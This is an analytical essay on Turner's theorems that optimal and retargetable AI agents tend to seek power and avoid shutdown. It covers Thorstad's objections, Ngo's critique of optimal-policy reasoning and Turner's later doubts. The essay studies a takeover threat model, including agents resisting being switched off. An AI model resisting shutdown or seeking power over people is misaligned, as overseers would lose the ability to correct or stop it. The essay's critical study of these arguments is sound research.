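The theorem counts every arrangement of rewards once, however unlikely anyone is to choose it. Suppose a designer wants a robot to end up switched off, but it could instead end up in any of ten other states. If the rewards are arranged at random, shutdown is the best outcome with probability 1/11. If the designer gives shutdown the highest reward 90% of the time and otherwise arranges the rewards at random, the probability rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/11, or about 91%, even though the environment and the orbit are the same.

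Turner and colleagues discuss this problem. They write that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking when the theorem's conditions hold. But there is prior information, because AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to pick out the members of an orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how people write reward functions, which the proof doesn't address.

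They also suspect that the incentives are stronger in more complex environments, where there are many more ways for power-seeking to be optimal than not. If the robot had a million other places to settle, shutdown would be best in only about one in a million arrangements. This is a large change for a designer who chooses at random, but for the designer who succeeds 90% of the time, the probability that shutdown is best only falls from 91% to 90%. One would have to show that complexity also makes designers fail more often before concluding that a larger majority of arrangements favoring power-seeking means a larger danger.

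Turner used an analogy to answer the objection that nobody picks goals at random. If you had good formal reasons to think that typing random strings usually blows up your computer and kills you, you wouldn't start typing your thesis just because it isn't random. You would type nothing until you understood what caused the explosions. The analogy is a good argument for caution while nobody knows how to specify safe goals, but it gives no estimate of how likely a carefully chosen goal is to lead to power-seeking.

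Turner also agreed, in an exchange with the same commenter, that the goals people might give an AI are highly structured. He thought instrumental convergence should still appear among such goals, perhaps if one gave more weight to simpler ones. The definition of POWER allows this weighting, since it accepts any bounded distribution over reward functions. But once the members of an orbit have different weights, counting them is no longer enough to show which action is more likely to be optimal, and one has to calculate that for the specific weights.

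### When giving up options is more likely to be optimal

The previous section described a detour in which the action that seeks more POWER is optimal less often. Before he had the orbit theorem, Turner gave another counterexample, in which an agent that always keeps its options open goes wrong for a different reason.

The agent starts at a crossroads. If it goes up, it reaches a glade and stays there forever. If it goes right, it reaches an oasis, then a rock, and then either some mountains or a house, where it stays. Each state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, and the chance that a draw is below x is x². This distribution is *negatively skewed*, meaning that high rewards are common and a minority of low ones pulls the average below the median. The average is 0.67 and the median is 0.71.

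Going up is optimal when

R(glade) ≥ (1 − γ) R(oasis) + (1 − γ)γ R(rock) + γ² max{R(mountains), R(house)}.

Turner stated that going up is optimal about 91% of the time at γ = 0.12, but his formula gives about 51%. Let Y be the right-hand side. The glade's reward is at least y with probability 1 − y², so going up is optimal with probability 1 − E[Y²]. At γ = 0.12, the oasis has a weight of 0.88, the rock 0.1056 and the final state 0.0144, which makes E[Y²] about 0.491.

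The counterexample still works, but the effect is small. Going right seeks more POWER, since the oasis has a POWER of 0.683 and the glade 0.667, yet going up is slightly more likely to be optimal. This is because the glade's value depends on a single draw, which is usually above average, while the value of going right is a weighted average of several draws and tends to stay closer to 0.67. With uniform rewards there is no skew, and going up is optimal just under half the time.

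The rewards here are IID, so this distribution is the only member of its orbit, and it alone is enough to show that going right is not more likely to be optimal for "most" distributions at γ = 0.12. For a more patient agent, with γ above about 0.43, going right is more likely to be optimal, and the probability that it is optimal approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues compare POWER to a mean and optimality probability to a median. A few goals that gain a lot from an action can raise its POWER, but they add no more to its optimality probability than goals that gain a little.

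The commenter also had an example that works for patient agents. A car is on a one-way street with five positions. At each of the first four it can stay or drive on, and the fifth represents shutdown. With uniform IID rewards, a patient agent has a POWER of 5/6 at the first position and 4/5 at the second. But driving on from the first position is optimal for 4/5 of goals, because the best place to stop is usually further along. Driving on is also optimal for 3/4 of goals at the second position and 2/3 at the third. So at most positions, most goals favour the action that lowers the agent's POWER.

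Turner replied that his theorem predicted this. Shutdown is the best place to stop for only one goal in five, so most optimal policies stop before it. The principle about separate sets of outcomes doesn't apply to the choice between staying and driving on, because a car that stays for now can still reach everything it could reach by driving on. His reply seems right, and the result about shutdown still holds. But "optimal policies tend to seek power" doesn't accurately describe what those policies do at each step. The paper says that forks with separate outcomes seem reasonably common when actions are irreversible, but it doesn't measure how common.

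### Goals about whole histories

Turner later found that the counting argument doesn't need an MDP, only an agent that maximizes expected utility over a finite set of *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes). The argument can therefore cover agents that see only part of the world, which addresses one of the paper's two main cautions but not the other, about learned policies.

This more general version requires deciding what counts as an outcome. Turner's example was an agent that watches an image through a webcam and flips one pixel per step for 50 steps. One possible first move "kills" the agent, meaning that nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees. A smaller example shows how much depends on the choice of outcomes.

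Suppose an agent controls a lamp and can see whether it is plugged in. The agent first decides whether to unplug the lamp permanently, then presses "on" or "off" three times. The buttons do nothing if the lamp is unplugged. If every outcome has a different value, the shares are as follows.

| What the agent's goal is about | Outcomes with the lamp plugged in | Outcomes with the lamp unplugged | Share of arrangements that favour leaving it plugged in |
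|---|---|---|---|
| The final state of the lamp | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Everything the agent sees | 8 | 1 | 8/9 |
| Everything the agent sees and does | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

In the second row, the goal can depend on whether the sequence is on-off-on or off-off-on, so the plugged-in lamp offers many more possibilities. In the third row, the goal can also depend on presses that have no effect. An agent with a dead lamp can still choose among eight sequences of presses, so it has no general reason to keep the lamp working. Turner concluded that instrumental convergence is strong for goals about what an agent observes, moderate for goals about states, and absent for arbitrary goals about observations and actions together, for which optimal behaviour would mostly look like random twitching.

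This also limits what follows from Omohundro's argument that self-improving systems would become rational in the economist's sense. Turner showed that relabeling the outcomes in a coherent set of preferences relabels the matching utility function in the same way, so the theorems apply to coherent preferences just as they do to utility functions. Coherence is therefore some evidence that an agent prefers to stay alive, but only in settings where the theorems imply such a tendency. If the agent can have any preferences at all about its own actions, we can't predict anything about what it will do from their coherence.

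One reply is that people want AI systems to bring about results, such as a clean room, and have little use for a system that values a particular sequence of button presses. Turner similarly attributed the power-seeking tendency to goals about observations or states of the world. He contrasted these with *approval-directed* designs, in which an agent chooses actions according to how much an overseer would approve of them.

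The commenter tried to show that the problem still arises for ordinary goals about states. If the environment contains a log of every action the agent has taken, each state includes the agent's full action history. All states then have equal POWER under IID rewards, and the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears. The commenter thought it made no sense for a log that affects nothing else to have this effect.

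Turner agreed about the mathematics. But goals carried over from the environment without the log don't depend on what the log contains, and they still favour avoiding shutdown. The tendency disappears only if we also count goals that give a separate, arbitrary reward to every possible log. He also thought the log was unnatural because, unlike a security camera, it would go on recording the agent's choices after the agent had been destroyed.

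The commenter responded that no special device is needed. If a world is deterministic and its dynamics are reversible, you can usually work out everything the agent did from a complete description of the world's present state. Turner accepted that such a world is essentially the case in the table's last row if the agent can observe all of it. If the agent can't, reversibility alone doesn't remove the tendency. So a claim about "most goals" in the real world depends on which differences between states we allow to count toward a goal, and the theorem takes that choice as given.

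### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad asks how strong instrumental convergence would have to be to support Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe. The argument's first three premises are that powerful AI agents will become possible, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy. The other premises are that some misaligned agents will seek power over humans, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity is completely disempowered, and that the disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

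Bostrom claims that certain things are useful for most goals and that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad adds a third claim, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. He argues that only the third claim is strong enough. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few of the people who would rob a bank are trying to take over the world.

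His first objection to the 2021 paper is *premise shifting*. The theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and the further step to taking resources from everyone else is a conjecture. On his reading, the shutdown result answers people who say we could simply switch off an AI that was trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that an AI would try. An agent that wants to be in the best position to achieve its goals might want to help humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

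Thorstad's reading is a little too narrow, because the corollary about shutdown doesn't assume that the agent already has a dangerous goal. A robot that only wants to fetch coffee could also have a reason to stop people from switching it off. But he is right that resisting shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and Turner and his co-authors proved nothing about whether one leads to the other. His objection applies to the theorem's use in an argument for catastrophe, not to the theorem itself.

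Thorstad's 2024 working paper also raises two general objections to the kind of agent that power-seeking theorems describe. The first, which he calls the *wise fool problem*, is that the agents are supposed to be clever enough to defeat humanity, yet they are modeled with tools from simple reinforcement learning. The second, *amorality*, is that many of the theorems consider agents with little moral understanding or motivation, although existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments.

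Neither objection seriously weakens the 2021 theorem. The definition of an optimal policy only concerns which actions it picks, so the policy may require any amount of planning and understanding. An orbit can also include reward functions that reward morally good outcomes, though the theorem gives them no extra weight. Both objections are more serious for anyone who wants to use an arbitrary reward function to model what an advanced AI would care about.

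Another objection concerns *threat durability*, or whether a danger would survive an easy fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. For example, with ten ordinary places to settle and 100 places in Dreamland, a patient agent's best outcome is in Dreamland for 100/110 (about 91%) of arrangements.

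Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two options. If they accept the result, the danger is easy to avoid by giving agents a Dreamland. If they say that a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, they give up the way of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

The second answer is more convincing, and it means Dreamland wouldn't work as a safety measure. An agent that already wants to make paperclips doesn't start wanting to count sheep because someone has added 100 ways to do it. The theorem compares rearrangements of rewards within one environment and doesn't cover how a particular agent's goal extends to new states. But the same answer is a problem for anyone who applies the theorem to real shutdown, because the result depends on having one state for "off" and many for everything else. They have to justify dividing up the world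 that way with a claim about what real agents are likely to care about. The theorem remains true in Dreamland, and the objection is again about the choice of model.

Thorstad's remaining objections are about how goals are weighted. In the working paper, Thorstad criticizes *designer neutrality*, the practice of assuming almost nothing about the people who build an agent. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, and a result that ignores those choices shows at most that designers need to use some judgment.

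In the later paper, Thorstad turns this into an objection about the agent itself. He describes an agent that values being shut down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of these values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. We could use the rearrangements to predict its behavior only if we thought it could easily have ended up with one of them. He compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her. Helping is the best option in only a quarter of the possible arrangements of his values, but that doesn't make it likely that he would have turned out to be a criminal.

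This objection is correct about the theorem, which doesn't cover how an agent comes to have its goal. But the comparison with Thorstad's own upbringing assumes that AI systems also learn their values in a way that makes the bad arrangements unlikely. To support this, he reports telling GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A good answer in a conversation is weak evidence about how a system would act if it could carry out such a plan. Neither the count of rearrangements nor the example of the old lady shows which goals training makes likely.

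## The 2022 theorem about retargetable decision-makers

The swap proof in the candy example requires little of the agent beyond changing its choice when the rewards are swapped. Optimal agents do this, but so do many agents that are far from optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) rebuilt the theory around this fact. Its theorem doesn't require the agent to act optimally or to observe the whole state of its environment, so it addresses both of the main cautions in the 2021 paper.

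### Retargetability

The paper's main example is a simplified Pac-Man game. Pac-Man can die to a nearby ghost, or he can escape and finish at a cherry or an apple. Here A is death and B is the set of two fruit endings. A decision-making procedure takes a *parameter* θ and returns p(A | θ) and p(B | θ), the probabilities of ending in A and in B. The parameter is often a utility function, but it can be anything that someone could have set differently.

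In the simplest case, θ is a whole number from 1 to 6. The procedure picks A if θ is 1 and B if θ is 2 to 6. If θ is 1, exchanging 1 with any of the other five numbers makes the procedure pick B. So one setting leads to death and five lead to fruit, although the procedure has no rewards, doesn't learn and has no information about ghosts.

A procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if some shuffle of the parameter turns every setting that makes A more probable into one that makes B more probable. Turner and Tadepalli contrast this with a "stubborn" procedure that picks A (death) whatever the setting. No shuffle can redirect it, even though B contains twice as many endings as A, so having more outcomes in B does not by itself make B more probable.

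The six-number example doesn't use the size of B. If the procedure picked fruit at 1 and death from 2 to 6, it would be retargetable from B to A, and most settings would kill Pac-Man. Anyone applying the theorem has to show that the redirections exist and which way they go.

The definition is also looser than the ordinary meaning of "retargetable". A procedure that ignores θ and picks one of the three endings at random counts as retargetable from death to fruit, because the definition only requires that settings favouring death can be redirected, and this procedure has no such settings.

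### The theorem and the number of redirections

A procedure is *n-retargetable* from A to B if there are n shuffles for each orbit that meet three conditions:

1. Each shuffle turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The new settings all belong to the set of settings under consideration.
3. Two different shuffles never produce the same new setting, even if they start from different ones.

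The main theorem says that every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A:

#{θ′ in the orbit of θ : p(B | θ′) > p(A | θ′)} ≥ n × #{θ′ in the orbit of θ : p(B | θ′) < p(A | θ′)}.

To prove the theorem, suppose k settings in an orbit favour A. Each of the n shuffles turns them into k different settings that favour B. By the third condition, these groups don't overlap, so at least n × k settings favour B. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit's settings therefore favour B. The six-number procedure has n = 5, which gives 5/6.

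The third condition is easy to miss. Turner and Tadepalli construct a procedure with six settings, three of which favour A. Two different shuffles each redirect all three to B, but the redirected settings overlap. Only three settings favour B in total, so the ratio is one to one, rather than the two to one that two shuffles would give without overlap.

The 2021 theorem guaranteed only n = 1 and left open whether a larger set of outcomes gives a larger majority. The 2022 theorem guarantees a ratio of n to one when B contains n complete copies of A. For a patient agent with ten places to settle other than shutdown, the ten-to-one ratio from the earlier count therefore holds in every orbit, even when some rewards are equal. Incomplete copies don't count, so three outcomes against two still guarantee only n = 1. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the ratio in such cases is 3/2.

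*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) restates the theorem for an agent that chooses between two sets of actions in a given state, with shuffled rewards as the redirections.

### Maximizers, satisficers and other decision rules

A utility maximizer chooses fruit in four of the six arrangements of utilities, as in the candy example. An agent that picks the ending with the lowest utility also chooses fruit in four of the six, so the majority doesn't come from pursuing a goal well.

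A *satisficer* picks at random among the endings worth at least some threshold t. This seems like a natural way to make an agent less extreme, and one might hope that it also gives the agent less reason to keep its options open. The six arrangements of endings worth 10, 5 and 0 give the following results.

| Threshold | Endings that are good enough | Arrangements favouring fruit | Ties | Arrangements favouring death |
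|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | The one worth 10 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Those worth 10 and 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | All three | 6 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 7, the satisficer behaves like a maximizer. At 3, it chooses fruit for certain if death is worth 0. Otherwise death and one fruit are both good enough, and it chooses each with probability 1/2. At 0, the chance of fruit is always 2/3. The ratio is at least two to one in every row, as the theorem requires. Turner and Tadepalli write that two thirds of the arrangements strictly favour fruit in all of their worked examples, but four of the six are ties in their own figures for a threshold of 3. Averaged over the six arrangements, the chance of surviving is 2/3 at every threshold.

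The general proof for satisficers goes like this:

1. Suppose that under some utility function the satisficer is more likely to choose death than fruit. The probability of death is then above 1/2.
2. Exchange the utilities of death and the cherry. The satisficer looks only at utilities, so the cherry now has the probability that death had. Fruit has become more likely than death.
3. Exchange death with the apple instead, and the apple gets that probability.
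4. The cherry and the apple can't both have a probability above 1/2. The two exchanges therefore never lead to the same utility function, and the satisficer is 2-retargetable.

The proof uses only the fact that the agent's choice depends on the utilities and not on how the endings are labeled. It therefore doesn't depend on the threshold, and it also works for many other rules. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for any rule that selects options by their expected utilities alone.

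One such rule is *Boltzmann rationality*, which gives each option a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the option's expected utility and T, the "temperature", controls how random the choice is. At T = 1, Pac-Man chooses death about 99.3% of the time if death is worth 10, about 0.7% of the time if it is worth 5, and almost never if it is worth 0. He is therefore more likely to choose death in two arrangements and fruit in four.

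*Quantilizers*, which some researchers have proposed as a safer alternative to maximizers, pick at random from a top fraction of their options, such as the best 10%. They also need a base distribution, which gives the probability of each option before the agent considers utilities. The proof covers only a uniform base distribution, in which every option starts out equally likely. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result also holds if every option in B starts out at least as likely as every option in A. Neither the proof nor the conjecture covers a base distribution that puts most of the probability on cautious options, which is presumably what a designer who wants a cautious agent would choose.

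In all these examples, the agent selects an *outcome* and then brings it about. Choosing a random ending is very different from pushing the joystick at random, which would probably get Pac-Man killed early. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. These agents don't have to want the best outcome, but they have to be able to reach whichever one they pick, which is still a strong assumption about competence.

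Like Turner's earlier argument about lotteries, the theorem doesn't require the agent to see the whole state. It also doesn't assume a finite environment, but Turner and Tadepalli did not see how to apply it to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

### Objectives built from features

People write reward functions that reward features, such as pellets eaten or goals scored, and nobody assigns a separate number to every possible game screen. This is a problem for the second condition. If a reward function gives 5 points for each sword, shuffling its rewards among the screens produces a function that rewards swords on some screens and not on others, with no pattern. Nobody would write that function, so if we consider only reward functions that people might write, the shuffle takes us out of the set and the proof fails.

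The solution is to shuffle the weights of the features. Suppose an agent chooses a room and stays there. On the left are two rooms with a triangle on the floor. On the right are three rooms, two with a circle and one with a star. If each room has a different reward, the best room is on the right in 3/5 of the ways to assign those rewards to the rooms. If the reward function is restricted to depend only on the shape, there are three weights to shuffle, one for each shape, and the majority grows to 2/3 because two of the three shapes are on the right.

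Other features make it smaller. If the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, there are only two weights to exchange, so half of the arrangements favour death, however many ways there are of staying alive.

Some features give no majority in either direction. Suppose going left takes the agent to coordinates (−1, −1), going right takes it to (1, 1), and the reward is a weighted sum of the two coordinates. The agent goes right if the weights add up to a positive number and left if they add up to a negative one. Swapping the weights doesn't change their sum, so it never changes which way the agent goes.

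This improves on shuffling arbitrary numbers, because people choose reward functions of this form. But someone still has to decide which features and weights are plausible, and that choice can determine the result.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The longest application is to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids deadly traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Rewards are rare, which makes the game very difficult for AI agents. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether a trained policy would leave the first room. They reason from the game's structure and other researchers' published results, and don't train any agents themselves.

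They begin with the player's first move, comparing "down" with the other four possible actions. A greedy agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward is 4-retargetable from "down" to the others.

They then prove the same for a simple learning algorithm. It makes 100 trials, usually taking the action with the highest estimated reward and exploring a different one with probability ε. Rewards are deterministic, and the algorithm remembers the exact reward of each action it has tried, so it only has to try the best action once. It therefore learns to take the best action with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 92% if ε is 0.1. The proof applies to a learned policy, but that policy is a single choice among five actions.

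The first move also shows that the result depends on what is shuffled. Suppose the agent dies unless it first goes down the ladder. If we shuffle the rewards of actions, then under most settings the agent takes one of the other four actions and dies. If we shuffle the rewards of later outcomes, most settings require the agent to stay alive, so it goes down. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that an agent retargetable only over actions is less concerning, though also less useful.

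For longer games, the 2022 paper considers an agent that maximizes the reward of the screen the player sees after 1,000 steps. This agent is n-retargetable from staying to leaving, where n is the number of final screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. If a million final screens required leaving and a thousand didn't, n would be 1,000. The true n is very large, because leaving makes many more rooms, scores and inventories possible.

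With a reward based on features, the ratio is much smaller. Suppose each item has a fixed, positive weight, and the final reward is the sum of the weights of the items in the inventory. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with the key or with nothing. An agent that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet, among other possibilities. Swapping the key's weight with the weight of any of these three items gives a ratio of at least three to one in favour of leaving.

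These results are about an agent that finds the best final screen by exhaustive search. For algorithms that have to learn, the argument depends on exploration.

Turner and Tadepalli use DQN, a well-known algorithm for training neural networks on Atari games, as a convincing negative example. In published experiments it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, so it never picked up the key in the first room. Every reward function that rewards only item pickups therefore gives it the same string of zeros. Changing the weights on the items can't change what DQN learns, so it isn't retargetable away from the first room.

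The positive example is a hypothetical algorithm that can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. Turner and Tadepalli give each item a different positive weight. They argue that if the trained policy stays in the first room, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, since otherwise the policy would have gone to get the sword. Swapping the two weights then makes training produce a policy that leaves, so at least as many weightings should lead to leaving as to staying.

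Turner and Tadepalli assume that if the algorithm can reach the sword while exploring and the sword is worth more, the trained policy will get it. A neural network might find the sword during training and still end up with the key, for example because the key is close and the network learned that route first. Turner and Tadepalli don't show that any particular algorithm avoids this. They also leave out the case in which every item is worth zero, because without a reward signal the network's inductive bias would keep it in the first room.

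The game also lets the agent carry both items out, which makes swapping the weights almost irrelevant. The key and the sword together are worth more than either alone, so a policy that reached the best possible inventory would leave under every positive weighting. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem requires, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that training works well.

Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm built to explore thoroughly that had recently solved the game, to be highly retargetable. They speculate that more impressive algorithms generally will be, since an algorithm is useful partly because people can direct it to many tasks. That seems plausible as a rough trend, but their evidence is a comparison of two algorithms on one game, without retraining either on shuffled rewards.

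"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" says that training a real-world agent on a task was not yet dangerous in 2022, because no agent could learn the complicated actions needed to keep people from switching it off. The paper argues that this will change as algorithms improve, and that trained agents will then tend to seek power for most reward functions. It labels part of this argument as speculation, including the idea that different rewards will train different internal goals into an agent.

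Thorstad extends his objection about premise shifting to the 2022 theorem. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that leaves the room gains options without reducing anyone else's, which is very different from taking power over people.

### From most settings to one agent

Turner and Tadepalli distinguish between the training process, which can be retargetable, and the trained policy, which can seek power. They also say that "tend to" in the title refers to a tendency across parameter settings. A planning program may have a slot for its utility function, so someone can redirect the same program by inserting a different one. A trained network usually has no such slot, so changing its reward function means training again, which produces a different network.

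A simple game shows why this matters. At each of T steps, the agent can stop or continue. The designer picks one step at which stopping earns a reward of 1, and stopping at any other step earns 0. So there are T possible reward functions, one for each step. Rewards are not discounted.

At the first step, one of these reward functions makes stopping optimal and the other T − 1 make continuing optimal. If T is a million, continuing is optimal for 999,999 of them. Swapping step 1 with any later step changes an optimal agent's choice from stopping to continuing, so n is T − 1. This is the six-number example with T numbers.

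Suppose the designer wants the agent to stop at step 436. She picks the reward function that rewards stopping at step 436, and if training works, the agent continues 435 times and then stops. Another 999,564 reward functions reward stopping at a later step and would have made the agent continue past step 436, but she didn't train it on any of them. The theorem doesn't imply that it is harder to train an agent to stop at step 436.

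Training could still fail for ordinary reasons, such as poor exploration. An agent that explored by flipping a coin at each step would have a 1 in 2⁴³⁵ chance of reaching step 436 in any one game, so it would almost certainly never discover the reward. It would keep stopping early, which is the opposite of what the count of reward functions suggests.

Retargetability lets the designer succeed. If changing the reward function had no effect on when the agent stopped, she couldn't make it stop at step 436. The same flexibility that produces a large majority for continuing also gives her control over the result, provided she can specify what she wants.

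As with the 2021 theorem, the count would be informative if something like a random draw picked the reward function. Design mistakes in the stopping game probably wouldn't resemble a random draw. A designer who miscounts by a few steps gets an agent that stops at 433 or 440, and she would have to make a very strange mistake to get one that continues to the end. With a complicated real-world objective, a small error in the reward function could have much larger effects, and the designer might not notice them. The theorem doesn't determine how likely such errors are or which reward functions in the orbit they would produce.

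## How Turner changed his assessment of the theorems

Turner still stands by the proofs, but he now thinks we can infer much less from them about trained agents than he once believed. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, told him this early on, but Turner disagreed in a long thread.

### The exchange with Richard Ngo

The two argued in the comments on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish. They most likely did so in 2020, because Turner had already presented his first theorems but still assumed that rewards were drawn at random, which he stopped doing in 2021.

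Turner claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. A highly intelligent planner that has no goals yet would probably develop such goals if trained on a random reward function. But a randomly initialized neural network would probably get stuck in a local optimum, a mediocre solution that no small change improves, and never form the concept of a goal. People also choose the rewards throughout training, so they might get intelligent agents that never learned to have large-scale ambitions.

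Turner accepted that the path of training matters. Ngo then went further, saying it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. If human neurons were arranged optimally for reproductive fitness, we would probably be born knowing a vast amount, but that doesn't help predict what people actually do.

Turner answered that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy. If a safety proposal fails for the optimal policy, he argued, its defender needs a strong explanation of why it would work for a suboptimal one. He admitted in a footnote that these proofs cover "tabular" algorithms, which keep a separate entry for every state and which nobody uses for serious problems. Ngo thought this conceded the point, because almost none of the interesting convergence results hold for neural networks. Ngo also denied that you need to understand optimal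 behaviour first. He knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but he could still say that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, wasn't going to take over the world.

Turner then compared himself to someone explaining how a spherical cow rolls downhill, and Ngo to someone objecting that real cows aren't spheres. He saw optimal agents as a relaxed problem, an easy version to solve before working out which real-world differences are important enough to add.

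Ngo replied that some simplified models leave people understanding less than before, and gave behaviourism as an example. An optimal tabular policy is a cheat sheet that lists the best move for every state. In very simple cases it looks like skill, but Ngo considered it a different phenomenon. In his version of the analogy, Turner could only model the cow by making it infinitely heavy, and what looked like the cow rolling downhill was the hill falling into a black hole.

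Turner agreed that you can't expect a smart agent to find every optimal trick. If some very convoluted series of actions gave an agent godlike power, nearly every goal would favour it, but that wouldn't help predict what the agent would do. He argued, however, that people can see that most goals go better if the agent isn't shut down, so a superintelligent agent should see it too. He also suggested replacing the optimal policy with whatever policy a given algorithm outputs for an environment and a reward function, which is close to the approach he and Tadepalli took in 2022.

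This works for an agent that already has a goal and plans how to reach it. Ngo doubted that training on a given reward function produces that kind of agent. He said that the goals neural networks tend to learn might look very different from the space of reward functions, and that networks might be good at producing agents that follow rules but bad at producing agents that plan toward outcomes. Turner agreed that this was an important consideration, but remained highly skeptical that the idealized theory made anyone worse at reasoning about real agents.

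Turner later added a note to the thread saying that Ngo had been very right about optimal policies and that he had been very wrong to disagree. He wrote that he had thought about the exchange several times since, and he called his failure to listen a serious error that made his work much less impactful. He still thinks the theorems yield interesting conclusions about agents with an internal utility function, meaning agents that describe possible outcomes in their own concepts, score them and choose plans based on the scores. The relevant function for such an agent is the one it plans with, regardless of the rewards it received in training.

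### Regrets about the choice of problem

In a September 2021 interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on alignment research, Turner was already using "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" to argue against designing AI to maximize an objective. He called objective maximization an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties we want from a transformative AI agent. A warning about what maximizers would do can be correct even if ordinary training never produces one. But Turner was still making forecasts about training, and in the 2022 paper he argued that trained agents would eventually tend to seek power.

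Turner finished his doctorate in 2022 and wrote about the mistakes he had made during it in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*. He thought he should have stopped working "way earlier" on power-seeking and on impact measures, which penalize an AI for large side effects. In the summer of 2019, Daniel Filan, who later interviewed him for the podcast, had advised him to put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner didn't feel ready and told himself he should read more papers first. He kept proving theorems because he enjoyed working on problems with clear boundaries. He considered this a mistake whether or not the theorems were useful.

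A commenter asked Turner why he wished he had stopped sooner. Turner replied by imagining someone in the future writing that alignment might not have been solved without his work on power-seeking, and said this didn't sound likely to happen. He added that this kind of test can unfairly make a research approach look small, but he thought it was fair here.

The commenter disagreed, arguing that someone might build on the formalism to design systems without power-seeking incentives, or with incentives limited to a safe set of options. The commenter also found the paper useful for persuading machine-learning researchers that alignment is hard, and had often referred people at DeepMind to it, because a NeurIPS paper is a much better reference for that audience than "The basic AI drives". This benefit depends on those readers drawing the right conclusion from the paper, and Turner later worried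 that they might not.

*Looking back on my alignment PhD* also lists both papers among the things he was proud of. He wrote that instrumental convergence had been a mystery to him in 2019 but no longer was.

Turner next expressed regret about how he had thought about reward. In the 25 July 2022 entry on his public list of mistakes, he wrote that he had failed to realize that training a policy with a reward signal need not produce a policy that seeks reward. He had already spent thousands of hours on theorems about reinforcement learning agents that were either optimal or trained by a "good enough" algorithm. He wrote that the realization might seem simple or obvious, but that it was how he began to doubt his view of alignment.

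### The warnings on the papers and posts

When Turner presented the 2022 paper online, he said he had put off sharing it. He felt that posting it would only make things worse, because he considered the usual worries about utility maximization subtly misguided. He thought the 2021 paper makes the mistake about reward very strongly. The 2022 paper makes it less strongly, he thought, because it covers utility functions and learned policies and he had edited it after noticing the problem. He also thought that the 2022 paper, unlike the 2021 paper, had a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes, which made it better for explaining power-seeking to machine-learning researchers.

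He also reported that he had added disclaimers about reward to the 2021 paper, and that the updated version was at least passable in this respect. The disclaimers are hard to find in the version dated 28 January 2023, whose main text has no explicit warning that reward may not be what a trained policy pursues. There, Turner and colleagues still expect their key conclusions to generalize beyond optimal policies, and they note that the field aims to improve learned policies toward optimality. A reader could easily conclude that the theorems will become more accurate as training improves, an inference Turner no longer trusts.

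Turner put a much blunter warning on the December 2019 post that introduced the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. In a note added at the top on 16 May 2023, he called the post beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gives a cripplingly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and that he expected it to harm the intuitions of readers who hadn't first absorbed his argument about reward.

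The post's 91% figure for the agent at the crossroads is wrong, but the error doesn't affect the theorems. In an older note in the same post, dated 21 July 2021, Turner said that the theorems no longer need independently drawn rewards, which made them more general than the post claimed. Within two years he had added that they hardly mattered for alignment. The two notes are compatible, because removing an assumption about how rewards are distributed doesn't help if the reward function isn't the agent's goal.

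### Thousands of hours and a possible retraction

In March 2024, Turner published a memo he had written for a retreat, arguing that much of the alignment field rests on confused ideas. One of them is that reinforcement learning typically creates systems that try to maximize reward. He wrote that this idea had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems.

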